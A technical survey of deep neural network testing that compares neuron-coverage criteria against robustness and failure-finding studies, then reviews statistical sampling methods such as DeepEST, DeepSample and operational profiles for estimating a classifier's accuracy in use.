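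In the six-neuron network, cutting each neuron's range in half gives $2^6 = 64$ combinations of halves, or cells, and the tests P and Q occupy two of them. With 100 neurons there are about $10^{30}$ cells, so 10,000 natural test images can occupy only a tiny share. If nearly every cell also contains inputs the network misclassifies, one correct answer in a cell is weak evidence about the other inputs there. A tool that looks for small changes to a seed image that cause errors will find failures whether or not it reaches a new cell.

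### Coverage and robustness in 100 networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks, 14 on MNIST digits and 11 on CIFAR-10 photographs, and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, adding the adversarial images from one attack to the original data each time, which gave 100 networks in total. For each one, they measured how much of the network the ordinary test set covered and how well the network resisted small deliberate changes to its input (its robustness).

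One of their two robustness measures, the global Lipschitz constant, is an upper bound on how much a network can amplify a change to its input. For one layer, it is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron, and the constants of successive layers are multiplied together. In the six-neuron network, the weights into $a_1$ are 4 and 1, which gives the first layer a constant of 5. The absolute weights into $b_2$ sum to 14, as do those into $b_3$, so the second layer has a constant of 14 and the two layers together have a constant of 70. If each input number changes by at most 0.01, no activation in the second layer can change by more than 0.7. The other measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a change to an input must be before it can alter the network's label. A robust network has a low Lipschitz constant and a high CLEVER score.

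Dong and colleagues compared these measures with coverage using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of pairs of networks in which the one with higher coverage is also more robust, minus the number in which it is less robust, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if three networks rank 1, 2, 3 on coverage and 1, 3, 2 on robustness, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so the correlation is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

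Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. No other criterion correlated significantly with either robustness measure on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the only positive correlation was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score. Most of the criteria correlated with each other, but the two that count activations outside the training range correlated mainly with one another.

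This comparison kept the test set the same and varied the network, so it shows whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. A tester usually wants to know which of two test sets is better for one network. A second analysis came closer to that question by comparing, for each network, the coverage gained by adding adversarial images to the test set with the robustness gained by retraining. The researchers found no correlation, except on CIFAR-10, where larger gains in top-k coverage were associated with smaller gains in the CLEVER score.

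Dong and colleagues suggest this is because retraining, unlike fixing a bug in a program, may change a network in many other ways. A test set can therefore expose real weaknesses without leading to a more robust network. Dong and colleagues also found that some correlations changed sign between families of networks, with those for the GoogLeNet family often opposite in sign to the others.

### Raising coverage on purpose

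Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately generated tests with higher coverage and measured what else changed. They used eight networks: four digit classifiers, two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, and two networks that predict a car's steering angle from a camera image. For each test suite, they took 100 images, divided equally among the classes, and used an attack to alter them.

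The attacks were Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes the network's error as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. To both they added a regularizer, an extra term that steers the search. For the first attack the program minimises

$$\alpha\,L\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)+\|\delta\|+w\sum_{l}D_{KL}\big(out_l(x+\delta)\,\|\,U\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to image $x$, and $L$ falls as the network's output $h$ moves away from the correct label $y$. The last term compares the activations in each layer $l$ with a uniform distribution $U$, in which all neurons are equally active. A layer gets a high penalty when a few neurons account for most of its activation, so a large weight $w$ pushes the search towards images that activate otherwise inactive neurons.

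In the six-neuron network, input A gives first-layer activations of (0.4, 0, 0). Rescaled to sum to 1, these become (1, 0, 0), whose divergence from uniform is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. Input P gives (0.3, 0.2, 0), which rescales to (0.6, 0.4, 0), with a divergence of 0.43. P differs from A by 0.1 in one number, but it activates $a_2$. An attack that moves from A to P reduces the penalty by $0.67w$.

Harel-Canada and colleagues varied $w$ from 0 to 100,000, the layers the regularizer applied to, and the strength of the attack. This gave 2,095 suites with over 200,000 images in total. At a threshold of 0.2, the original images covered 22.8% of neurons on average, and the altered images covered about 17% more in relative terms. The regularizer did not always raise coverage. For one of the steering networks, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16%.

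They then measured three properties of each suite. The first was the share of altered images that the network got wrong. To score steering answers as right or wrong, they sorted the angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees.

The second property was naturalness, which they estimated with two scores developed for judging computer-generated images. Both scores use Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

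The Inception Score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images fall into many different classes. If $p(y|x)$ is its distribution over labels for image $x$ and $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions,

$$IS=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

With two classes and two images, the score is 1.44 if the classifier gives (0.9, 0.1) for the first image and (0.1, 0.9) for the second. If the images are so noisy that it gives (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the score is 1.02. If both images get (0.9, 0.1), the score is 1, the minimum, however clear they are, because the set has no variety.

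The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It describes each image by the numbers in one of the classifier's last layers, fits a normal distribution to each set and measures the distance between the two distributions. With a single number per image it is

$$FID=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

If that number has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the original images, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5 in the altered ones, the distance is 1.25. A lower FID means the altered images are closer to the originals. The full FID uses the covariances of 2,048 numbers, and 100 images are too few to estimate those well.

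Neither score suits handwritten digits, because both depend on the structure of photographs, such as foregrounds and backgrounds. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore left MNIST, and so half of their networks, out of the naturalness analysis. They had evidence on naturalness only from the two CIFAR-10 classifiers and the two steering networks. They cite earlier work showing that the scores carry over from ImageNet to several other datasets, including CIFAR-10, but none of the datasets they name contains driving video.

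The third property was how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes, which they called output impartiality. They measured it with Pielou's evenness, a score that ecologists use for the mix of species in a habitat. If a share $p_k$ of the predictions goes to class $k$ and there are $C$ classes,

$$J=-\frac{\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln C}$$

With two classes, an equal split gives 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, and a suite in which every image gets the same label gives 0.

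### How the 64 results divide

The paper's best-known finding is that only 2 of 64 correlations between coverage and failures were strongly positive (at least 0.7), while 33 were negative. For naturalness, 1 was strongly positive and 44 were negative, and for evenness the figures were 3 and 21.

The three totals are all 64 but cover different combinations. For failures and evenness, 64 is eight networks times four thresholds times two attacks. Eight of these combinations have no result for failures, and four have none for evenness. For naturalness, only four of the networks remain, but each combination has two scores, which again gives 64. The table classifies only the correlations that exist. Lower FID values are better, so for FID "favourable" means a negative correlation.

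| Property | Strong, favourable | Other favourable | Other unfavourable | Strong, unfavourable | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 | 21 | 32 | 1 | 8 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 19 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| Evenness | 3 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 4 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues claim in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer failures found, more biased predictions and inputs that are less natural. The correlations with failures fall on both sides of zero, and most are weak, which suggests that coverage predicts failures poorly, not that raising it is harmful. The naturalness results are more one-sided, with ten strong unfavourable correlations and one strong favourable one. But more than half of the naturalness results for PGD were not statistically significant, and 8 of the 32 FID correlations contradict the paper's statement that raising coverage invariably raises FID.

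For evenness, 39 of the 60 correlations are positive. The main evidence that coverage biases predictions comes from a separate experiment with digits. Different digits activate different numbers of neurons, and images of the digit 8 tend to have high coverage at most thresholds, while images of 6 have low coverage. The researchers took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, and the network labelled 45% of the altered images as 8. An attack can easily raise coverage by pushing every digit towards the class that activates the most neurons.

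The reported evenness of 0.26 for this altered set does not fit the paper's own definition. If one of ten classes gets 45% of the predictions, evenness is lowest when a single other class gets all the rest, which gives about 0.30. The reported figure is therefore probably wrong, but the skew towards 8 doesn't depend on it.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked the tests generated by *DeepXplore* and *DeepTest*, in case another way of raising coverage gave better tests. Coverage had no strong favourable correlation with any of the three properties for *DeepXplore*, and only one for *DeepTest*, with evenness at a threshold of 0.5. Many of the generated driving images were completely white but were still labelled with the original scene's steering angle. A person couldn't tell the right angle from a white image either, so a network's failure on one is not informative.

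They also question the premise that each neuron detects its own feature. Visualisations show single neurons that respond to cats, foxes and cars. Even if every neuron detected one feature, full neuron coverage would be a weak target. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image with both activates both neurons, so a test set could cover both neurons without including a road with only a vehicle, only a sign, or neither. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ on-off patterns, and one pattern, all neurons on, is enough for full coverage.

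### Test sets of the same size

The *DeepGauge* experiments doubled the size of the test set, which by itself tends to raise coverage. Suppose the range of a neuron's outputs on the training data is divided into ten sections, and its output for an ordinary image is equally likely to fall in any of them. Ten images then cover $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of the sections on average, and twenty cover 88%, even when all twenty are ordinary images.

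In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial images raised coverage no more than ordinary images did on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. A set of 5,000 ordinary test images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

Their main experiment used nine pairs of dataset and network, covering digits, photographs, driving and spoken words. For each attack they built 500 test sets of the same size, each with a randomly chosen share of adversarial inputs, and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure whether coverage rose with that share. The correlation is 1 if coverage always rises with the share and −1 if it always falls. The counts below are for sets of 1,000 inputs, and each case is one network under one attack. Sets of 100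 and 500 inputs gave similar trends.

| Criterion | Cases at 0.4 or above | Cases at −0.4 or below | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| Top-3 neuron coverage | 2 | 8 | 29 |
| k-multisection coverage | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 3 | 1 | 29 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 5 | 1 | 29 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 5 | 5 | 25 |

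For one steering network, for example, k-multisection and top-3 coverage both had correlations of about −0.98 with the share of altered images, whether the alteration covered part of the image or changed its lighting. A tester who chose the set with the highest coverage would have got the fewest altered images.

The main evidence for activation-based measures is the result for likelihood-based surprise. Its correlation was at least moderate for five of the nine networks, including a digit classifier (0.91 to 0.92) and both steering networks (0.71 to 0.99). Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing a test's activations with those of the training data is more promising than counting which neurons or sections the tests reach. Strong activation coverage, which also uses the training data as a reference, did best among the structural criteria.

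This result depends heavily on the upper bound of the surprise scale, which in the main experiment was the largest surprise of any test input. Lowering the bound so that the most surprising 10% of inputs fell outside the scale reduced the correlations for the digit classifier from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For ResNet-20, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, they fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85. The adversarial inputs probably occupied much of the top of the original scale, where each could fill a bucket that no ordinary input had reached. Testers have no guide for choosing the bound, and a different choice can turn the correlation from positive to negative.

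The bucket count can also miss differences in the surprise values. For one photograph classifier, many adversarial images were more surprising than the ordinary ones, but their values were so close together that they fell into a few buckets. In the six-neuron example, R has a surprise of 11.0 and fills the fourth bucket, and a thousand more inputs with a surprise near 11 would fill no other bucket. The measure worked poorly on photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-100 because it compares an input with training data from the class that the network predicts, and these networks predict the wrong class for about 29% to 35% of ordinary test images.

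### Coverage as a guide to search and repair

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) tested coverage as a guide to where to look for failures, a use it could have even if it is a poor score for a finished test set. Their paper, *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with gradient-based generation, which changes pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. The coverage-guided method was worse at both uncovering failures and making networks more robust through retraining.

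*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated this study with an additional larger network and higher-resolution images, and confirmed the result. It also examined the finding that retraining a network on gradient-based examples did not repair the failures found by the coverage-driven method. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to the coverage-driven tools' ability to also use transformations that a gradient cannot guide. But when the replication restricted the coverage-driven method to changes that a gradient can guide, retraining still did not repair its failures. The coverage-driven method therefore finds some failures that the stronger, gradient-based attack doesn't help to fix. This is a reason to use more than one source of tests, though it doesn't show that the coverage score itself led the search to those failures.

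Another way to judge the criteria is metamorphic testing, which *DeepTest* uses when it transforms a road scene and compares the steering angles. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) used this approach and found some of the metrics useful but not robust.

### Confounds in these studies

Fixing the size of the test sets rules out size as an explanation for the results, but the choice of threshold could also explain them. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the same test sets at four thresholds, so their 64 results are not independent. The sign of the correlation between coverage and failures can depend on the threshold. For one digit classifier under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at 0.2.

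A correlation can also be large when coverage barely changes. At a threshold of 0, the original images already activated 96.5% of the neurons in DenseNet121, one of the photograph classifiers. The altered images raised this by an average of only 0.04% in relative terms, which is too small to be of much use to a tester. Yet the correlation between coverage and failures under Carlini–Wagner was −0.83, the only strong negative correlation with failures.

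The results also depend on the attack. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method changes an image by a fixed step, while the other three attacks on photographs try to keep the change small. Fast gradient sign images therefore lie farther from ordinary ones and more easily push neurons beyond their training range. For ResNet-20, strong activation coverage correlated at 0.72 with the share of these images, but at 0.06 to 0.14 with the share of images from the other attacks. Testing with the fast gradient sign method alone would have made strong activation coverage look effective.

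When an attack produces the failures, their number depends on the attack's strength. Some of the altered images may be invalid inputs, like the white road scenes, and later work found that invalid inputs can also increase coverage.

The hardest confound to remove is a common cause of coverage and failures, such as the weight $w$ on the regularizer in the experiments of Harel-Canada and colleagues. As they increased $w$ from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell steadily from 65% to 35%. This is experimental evidence that the regularizer interferes with the attack, which has to satisfy two goals at once, but it doesn't show that coverage gained in some other way would reduce failures. A higher limit on pixel changes probably increases both coverage and failures, because it leaves more room for unusual activations and makes the network easier to fool. The sign of the overall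 correlation may therefore depend on which settings the researchers included.

They acknowledge part of this, describing their result as a lack of correlation and not of causation. They don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, but they warn against using it as the objective when generating tests.

That warning holds despite the confounds, because their digit experiment shows directly that a search can raise coverage by turning images into 8s, and this result doesn't depend on the correlations. The evidence also counts against the claim that a higher score indicates more failures. Chen and colleagues found no case in which plain neuron coverage had even a moderate positive correlation with the adversarial share once size was fixed. The evidence is much weaker for the opposite claim, that high coverage makes a test set worse at finding failures, since it relies on small correlations and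 one particular way of raising coverage.

Most of this evidence concerns adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues also built test sets from ordinary images alone and compared their coverage with the share of images the network got wrong. Across these sets and the mixed ones, they again generally found no moderate or strong positive correlation between structural coverage and the share of failures. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) reached a similarly negative conclusion for natural inputs in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*.

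## Sampling and weighting tests to estimate accuracy in operation, from 2019

Testers usually want to know how often the network will fail in use, and coverage scores are a proxy for this. From 2019, some researchers instead used tests to estimate the operational failure rate $\lambda$ statistically. The tester may already have labelled tests from the wrong distribution and need to correct for the mismatch, or may have many unlabelled inputs from operation but be able to label only a few.

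### Weighting tests by their probability in operation

Suppose the tests came from a distribution $q(x)$ and not from the operational distribution $p(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ inside the integral leaves the failure rate unchanged:

$$\lambda=\int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_q\big[w(x)\,I(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A tester can therefore use importance weighting to estimate $\lambda$ from tests drawn from the wrong distribution, counting each test $w(x)$ times. In practice, statisticians usually divide by the sum of the weights, $\hat\lambda=\sum w_iI_i/\sum w_i$, so the weights need to be right only up to a constant factor. For raw images, both densities would have to come from a generative model. With an operational profile, the weight is a class's probability in operation divided by its share of the tests.

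Suppose a team tests an obstacle detector on 250 images in each of four kinds of weather.

| Weather | Probability in operation | Weight | Failures in 250 tests | Contribution to $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.70 | 2.80 | 1 (0.4%) | 0.28 points |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 (2%) | 0.40 points |
| Fog | 0.09 | 0.36 | 20 (8%) | 0.72 points |
| Snow | 0.01 | 0.04 | 50 (20%) | 0.20 points |

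The raw failure rate is 76 in 1,000, or 7.6%, and the weighted rate is 1.6%. The raw rate is almost five times too high because half of the tests show fog or snow, which make up only a tenth of operation.

Unequal weights usually cost precision, because a few heavy tests dominate the average. If every test result had the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average would have variance $\sigma^2\sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$, whereas an ordinary average of $m$ tests has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

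$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,153, so the 1,000 tests are worth about 465.

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, and it is exact only if the detector fails equally often in all weather. Here the clear-weather tests have the largest weights, but they rarely fail and so add little noise. The estimated failure rate of 1.6% has a standard error of about 0.37 percentage points, slightly lower than the 0.40 points expected from 1,000 tests drawn from operation. But that standard error relies on a single clear-weather failure. The estimate would have been 1.3% with no such failure and 1.9% with two. An effective sample size far below the actual one suggests that a few results account for most of the estimate.

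Weighting cannot make up for a class that has no tests. Without the snow images, the team would know that the other weather contributes 1.4 points and that snow adds between 0 and 1 point.

### Choosing a small set to label

Labelling inputs is often more expensive than collecting them. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, by Zenan Li and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital that wants to check a model it has bought on its own MRI scans. The hospital can collect scans easily, but deciding whether one shows a malignant growth may take a biopsy. Li and colleagues try to choose $n$ inputs from a large unlabelled set so that the model's accuracy on those $n$ is as close as possible to its accuracy on the whole set.

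Their approach splits the variance of the outcome. Let $H$ be 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $Z$ be something the tester can observe without a label. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[H]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(H\,|\,Z)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H\,|\,Z]\big)$$

If the labelled sample has the same proportions of $Z$ values as operation, the second term no longer adds error to the estimate. In the weather example, weather accounts for only 0.0008 of the total variance of 0.0157, so a sample with the same mix of weather as operation would need about 5% fewer labels for the same precision. To reduce the number further, the tester needs a $Z$ that nearly determines whether the network is right.

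The choice of tests can be guided by the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any label. Li and colleagues sorted the inputs into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%, and took 20%, 40% and 40% of their tests from these groups. For three digit classifiers, the variance of the estimate was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of simple random sampling. For classifiers trained on data in which two digits, such as 8 and 0, had swapped labels, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling, because these classifiers gave wrong labels with high confidence. Confidence therefore failed as a guide when the network did not suit its inputs, which is the problem an operational test is meant to detect.

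Li and colleagues instead used the activations in the last hidden layer, which they expected to be more stable than the network's confidence when inputs change. They divided each neuron's output range into 20 equal sections, much as k-multisection coverage does, and compared the share of inputs in each section. For $m$ neurons, where $P_S$ is the share among all operational inputs and $P_T$ the share in the labelled sample, they minimised the average cross-entropy:

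$$\overline{CE}(T)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{z}P_S^{\,i}(z)\,\log P_T^{\,i}(z)$$

Suppose one neuron has two sections and 80% of operational inputs fall in the lower one. A sample of ten with eight low and two high has a cross-entropy of 0.50, compared with 0.54 for a nine-to-one split and 0.69 for an even split. All three samples cover both sections, so they have the same k-multisection coverage, but the cross-entropy is lowest for the sample that matches operation. Li and colleagues point out that coverage criteria in effect treat every section as equally probable, which would make the even split the best sample.

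Trying every possible sample would take too long, so the program starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that gives the lowest cross-entropy, and repeats this until the sample reaches the labelling budget. The tester labels the selected inputs and reports the unweighted share that the network gets right.

Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments, most with 35 to 180 labels and 50 repetitions at each size. They used digit classifiers, networks that predict steering angles, and two networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They altered some operational inputs to imitate different light, a low-resolution camera or an attacker covering part of the camera's view. The variance of their estimates was between 0.375 and 0.708 of that of random sampling. Since the variance of a random sample's estimate is inversely proportional to its size, their method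 would need 29% to 62% fewer labels to reach the same variance, and typically about half as many. The reduction was smallest for the most accurate network, which classified 98.7% of digits correctly.

The method estimates accuracy as the plain share of correct answers in the sample. This estimate is unbiased only if a sample that matches the operational data neuron by neuron also contains the same share of failures as the operational data. That isn't guaranteed, because the program treats the neurons as independent and ignores combinations of activations.

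### Oversampling likely failures

A sample that imitates operation also contains few failures to learn from, a drawback that Frankl and colleagues described. In 2021, Guerriero and colleagues proposed DeepEST, which picks inputs that the network probably gets wrong and then corrects the accuracy estimate for this selection.

The correction is importance weighting over a finite list. Each of the $N$ operational inputs has probability $1/N$ in operation. If the program selects input $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ at each draw, its weight is $1/(N\pi_i)$, and for $n$ draws the estimated failure rate is

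$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{I_i}{\pi_i}$$

Statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. Suppose a network's confidence on five operational inputs is 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Selecting in proportion to one minus confidence gives selection probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the network fails only on the first input and two draws include it once, the estimated failure rate is $\tfrac{1}{10}\cdot\tfrac{1}{0.5}$, or 20%, which is the true rate. If the network fails only on the fifth input, the estimate is 100% when two draws include that input once and 0% when they miss it. The estimator is unbiased in both cases, but in the second it equals the true rate only when averaged over many samples.

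DeepEST also adapts as it goes, using a technique from surveys of rare populations. It picks the first test at random. For each later test, it follows its suspicions with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks at random again. The suspicion can come from low confidence, from either kind of surprise adequacy, or from a combination of confidence and distance-based surprise. At step $k$ the program has already found $F$ failures and picks input $i$ with probability $q_{k,i}$, which gives a step estimate of

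$$z_k=\frac{1}{N}\Big(F+\frac{I_i}{q_{k,i}}\Big)$$

The final estimate is the average over all steps.

Suppose $N$ is 1,000, the first ten tests included two failures, and the next input had a 1% chance of selection. If that input fails, the step estimate is $(2+100)/1000$, or 10.2%. If it passes, the estimate is 0.2%. An input that does not look likely to fail can be selected only by a random pick, so its chance of selection is $0.2/990$, about 0.0002. If such an input fails, the step estimate is 495%, and in a run of 200 tests this step adds about 2.5 percentage points to the final result. With five such failing inputs in the dataset, about one run in five would select at least one.

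Guerriero and colleagues compared DeepEST with random sampling and the cross-entropy method on five networks, using 200 tests and 30 repetitions. Precision here is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method, so a value above 1 means a better estimate than random sampling.

| Network's data and accuracy | Failures found, random | Failures found, DeepEST (confidence) | Failures found, DeepEST (combined) | Precision, cross-entropy | Precision, DeepEST (confidence) | Precision, DeepEST (combined) |
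|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 7.86 |
| Digits, 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 16.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 2.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100, 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

On every network, the version of DeepEST guided by confidence found the most failures but estimated accuracy less precisely than random sampling. The combined version was much more precise than random sampling on both digit classifiers but less precise on two of the three photograph classifiers. Guerriero and colleagues write in their abstract that DeepEST detects 5 to 30 times more failures than existing methods, but on CIFAR-100 the best version found only 2.3 times as many as random sampling.

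The table is also an independent check of the cross-entropy method. If the method needed only half the labels, its precision would be about 2, but it was close to 2 or higher on only one of the five networks. With 30 repetitions, chance alone can change such a ratio by a factor of about two in either direction, so the experiment does not rule out that the method needs fewer labels, though a reliable halving looks optimistic. On CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy estimates also began to drift from the true accuracy at 200 tests and above.

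A small random sample may contain none of an accurate network's failures. On the best digit classifier, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no failures and so gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. About that many would be expected by chance for samples of 50.

### A larger comparison in 2024

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight sampling methods on eleven networks, with five sample sizes from 50 to 800 and 30 repetitions each, for 33,000 runs in total. For the classifiers, they split the public datasets differently from usual, because networks tend to be less accurate on new data than on a familiar test set. They trained the digit classifiers on only 7,000 images, for example, and kept 60,500 as the operational dataset.

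Five of the methods were new. The simplest selects inputs in proportion to a suspicion score and applies the Hansen–Hurwitz correction. Another randomly divides the inputs into as many groups as there are tests, then selects one from each group in the same way. A stratified method groups inputs with similar scores and follows Neyman allocation, which gives each group tests in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. In the weather example, Neyman allocation would use about 440 clear images, 280 with rain, 240 with fog and 40 with snow. The standard error would be about 0.32 points, the same as from roughly 1,560 random tests. A tester doesn't know the standard deviations of the results in advance, so the stratified method uses the spread of each group's suspicion scores instead.

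With confidence as the source of suspicion, samples of 200 contained the following numbers of failures on average.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Stratified | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Proportional to suspicion | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Guerriero and colleagues found that DeepEST gave some of the worst estimates of accuracy, as did a new method that picks a group of inputs in proportion to the group's total suspicion and then picks an input from it. The other methods estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling for the digit classifiers and most other networks. On CIFAR-100 with confidence as the guide, random sampling was among the three best. Selecting in proportion to suspicion found two to five times as many failures as random sampling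 for the same number of labels, usually with little or no loss of precision. No method consistently gave much better estimates than random sampling, so the experiments are stronger evidence that such selection finds more failures per label than that it reduces the number of labels needed to estimate accuracy.

The worst estimation errors came from inputs that the network got wrong with high confidence. Such inputs are very unlikely to be selected, so they carry a very large weight when they are, as in the five-input example. For the two-stage method, a few of these outliers were so large that in three cases the error was smaller with 50 tests than with 800. Random sampling, which uses no suspicion score, was the most stable method as the sample size grew.

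For two steering networks, the benefit of selecting tests by a score depended on which score was used. On one network, a random sample of 200 contained about 18 predictions that were off by at least 12.5 degrees. Selecting in proportion to likelihood-based surprise raised this to about 33. Scores based on how badly autoencoders, including a VAE, reconstruct the image gave 18 or 19, hardly better than random sampling.

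### Writing down the operational profile

All of these sampling methods need a large set of inputs from operation, which may not exist before a system goes into service. Wiesbrock proposes writing the operational profile down instead, as a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations. Wiesbrock uses one to divide the operating conditions of an automatic train into classes, such as snow, a regional line and a signal close to the track, and gives each class a probability.

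A complete table of such probabilities is too large to fill in by hand, since ten properties with five values each already give almost ten million combinations. Experts therefore state only the marginal probability of each value, meaning how often it occurs overall, and describe how the properties depend on each other. Weather services and railway statistics can supply many of the marginal probabilities.

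A dependency can be a simple rule, such as that it never snows when it is warm. Suppose it is cold 40% of the time and snows 10% of the time. If temperature and snow were independent, it would be warm and snowing 6% of the time. Under the rule, it is cold with snow 10% of the time, cold without snow 30% and warm without snow 60%, which leaves both marginal probabilities unchanged.

Looser dependencies require an algorithm. For example, an expert might say that faster types of railway line have gentler curves. The algorithm finds a joint distribution that keeps both sets of marginal probabilities and puts as much probability as possible close to that relationship. This is an optimal transport problem, which standard software can solve. The result below uses made-up probabilities for three types of line and three types of curve.

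| | Sharp curve (0.4) | Medium curve (0.4) | Gentle curve (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban line (0.2) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Regional line (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High-speed line (0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The rows and columns add up to the stated probabilities. A real railway will not follow the pattern so strictly, so the expert can set a noise level. The method then spreads some probability to neighbouring cells and rescales the rows and columns until they add up to the stated probabilities again. At very high noise, the two properties become independent, and sharp curves on high-speed lines get a probability of 0.12.

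The algorithm turns each joint distribution into conditional probabilities. For example, a high-speed line has a gentle curve with probability $0.2/0.3$, or two thirds. Linked together, these probabilities form a Bayesian network, from which a program can sample complete scenes. It first samples the type of line, then the curves given that type, and so on. Each sampled scene is an abstract test case. The program then fills in concrete values, for example by turning "fast" into 87 km/h, and a simulator can render the scene as an image.

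Wiesbrock wants testers to keep splitting classes until the network is likely to fail equally often throughout each class, though he concedes that they can hardly do this systematically. Because the scenes come from a stated distribution, ordinary statistics then determines how many the tester needs. Let $p_0$ be the highest failure rate the customer will accept and $p$ the rate the tester expects. If $\alpha$ is the chance of rejecting a good system and $\beta$ the chance of accepting a bad one, the tester needs

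$$n\ge\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,s+z_{1-\beta}\,s_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2$$

tests. Here $s=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $s_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ are the standard deviations of a single test result at the two failure rates, and each $z$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution. With $p_0=1\%$, $p=0.5\%$ and both error rates at 5%, this comes to about 3,130 tests. Wiesbrock also mentions a requirement that a train detect 99.9999% of people on the track, and the same calculation then gives about 31.5 million. He recommends simulation for producing tests on a large scale. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), an earlier paper by Wiesbrock and Jürgen Grossmann, listed the estimation of sample sizes as a matter to revisit.

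Testers can use the same model to reinterpret old test results. They assign each test to a class and weight it by the class's modelled probability divided by the class's share of the tests, as in the weather example. This works only if every class that matters in operation has at least one test. Wiesbrock cautions that re-weighting changes the statistical significance of the results, and the effective sample size gives a rough idea of how much.

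An average over the whole profile can hide a group for which the system does badly. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector may miss a person at most once in $10^8$ cases. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of $10^{-10}$ and dark-skinned people at $2\cdot10^{-8}$. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about $10^{-8}$ and the detector appears to pass, although it misses dark-skinned people twice as often as the limit allows. He therefore wants testers to take one group at a time, recalculate the other probabilities given that group, and apply the limit to it.

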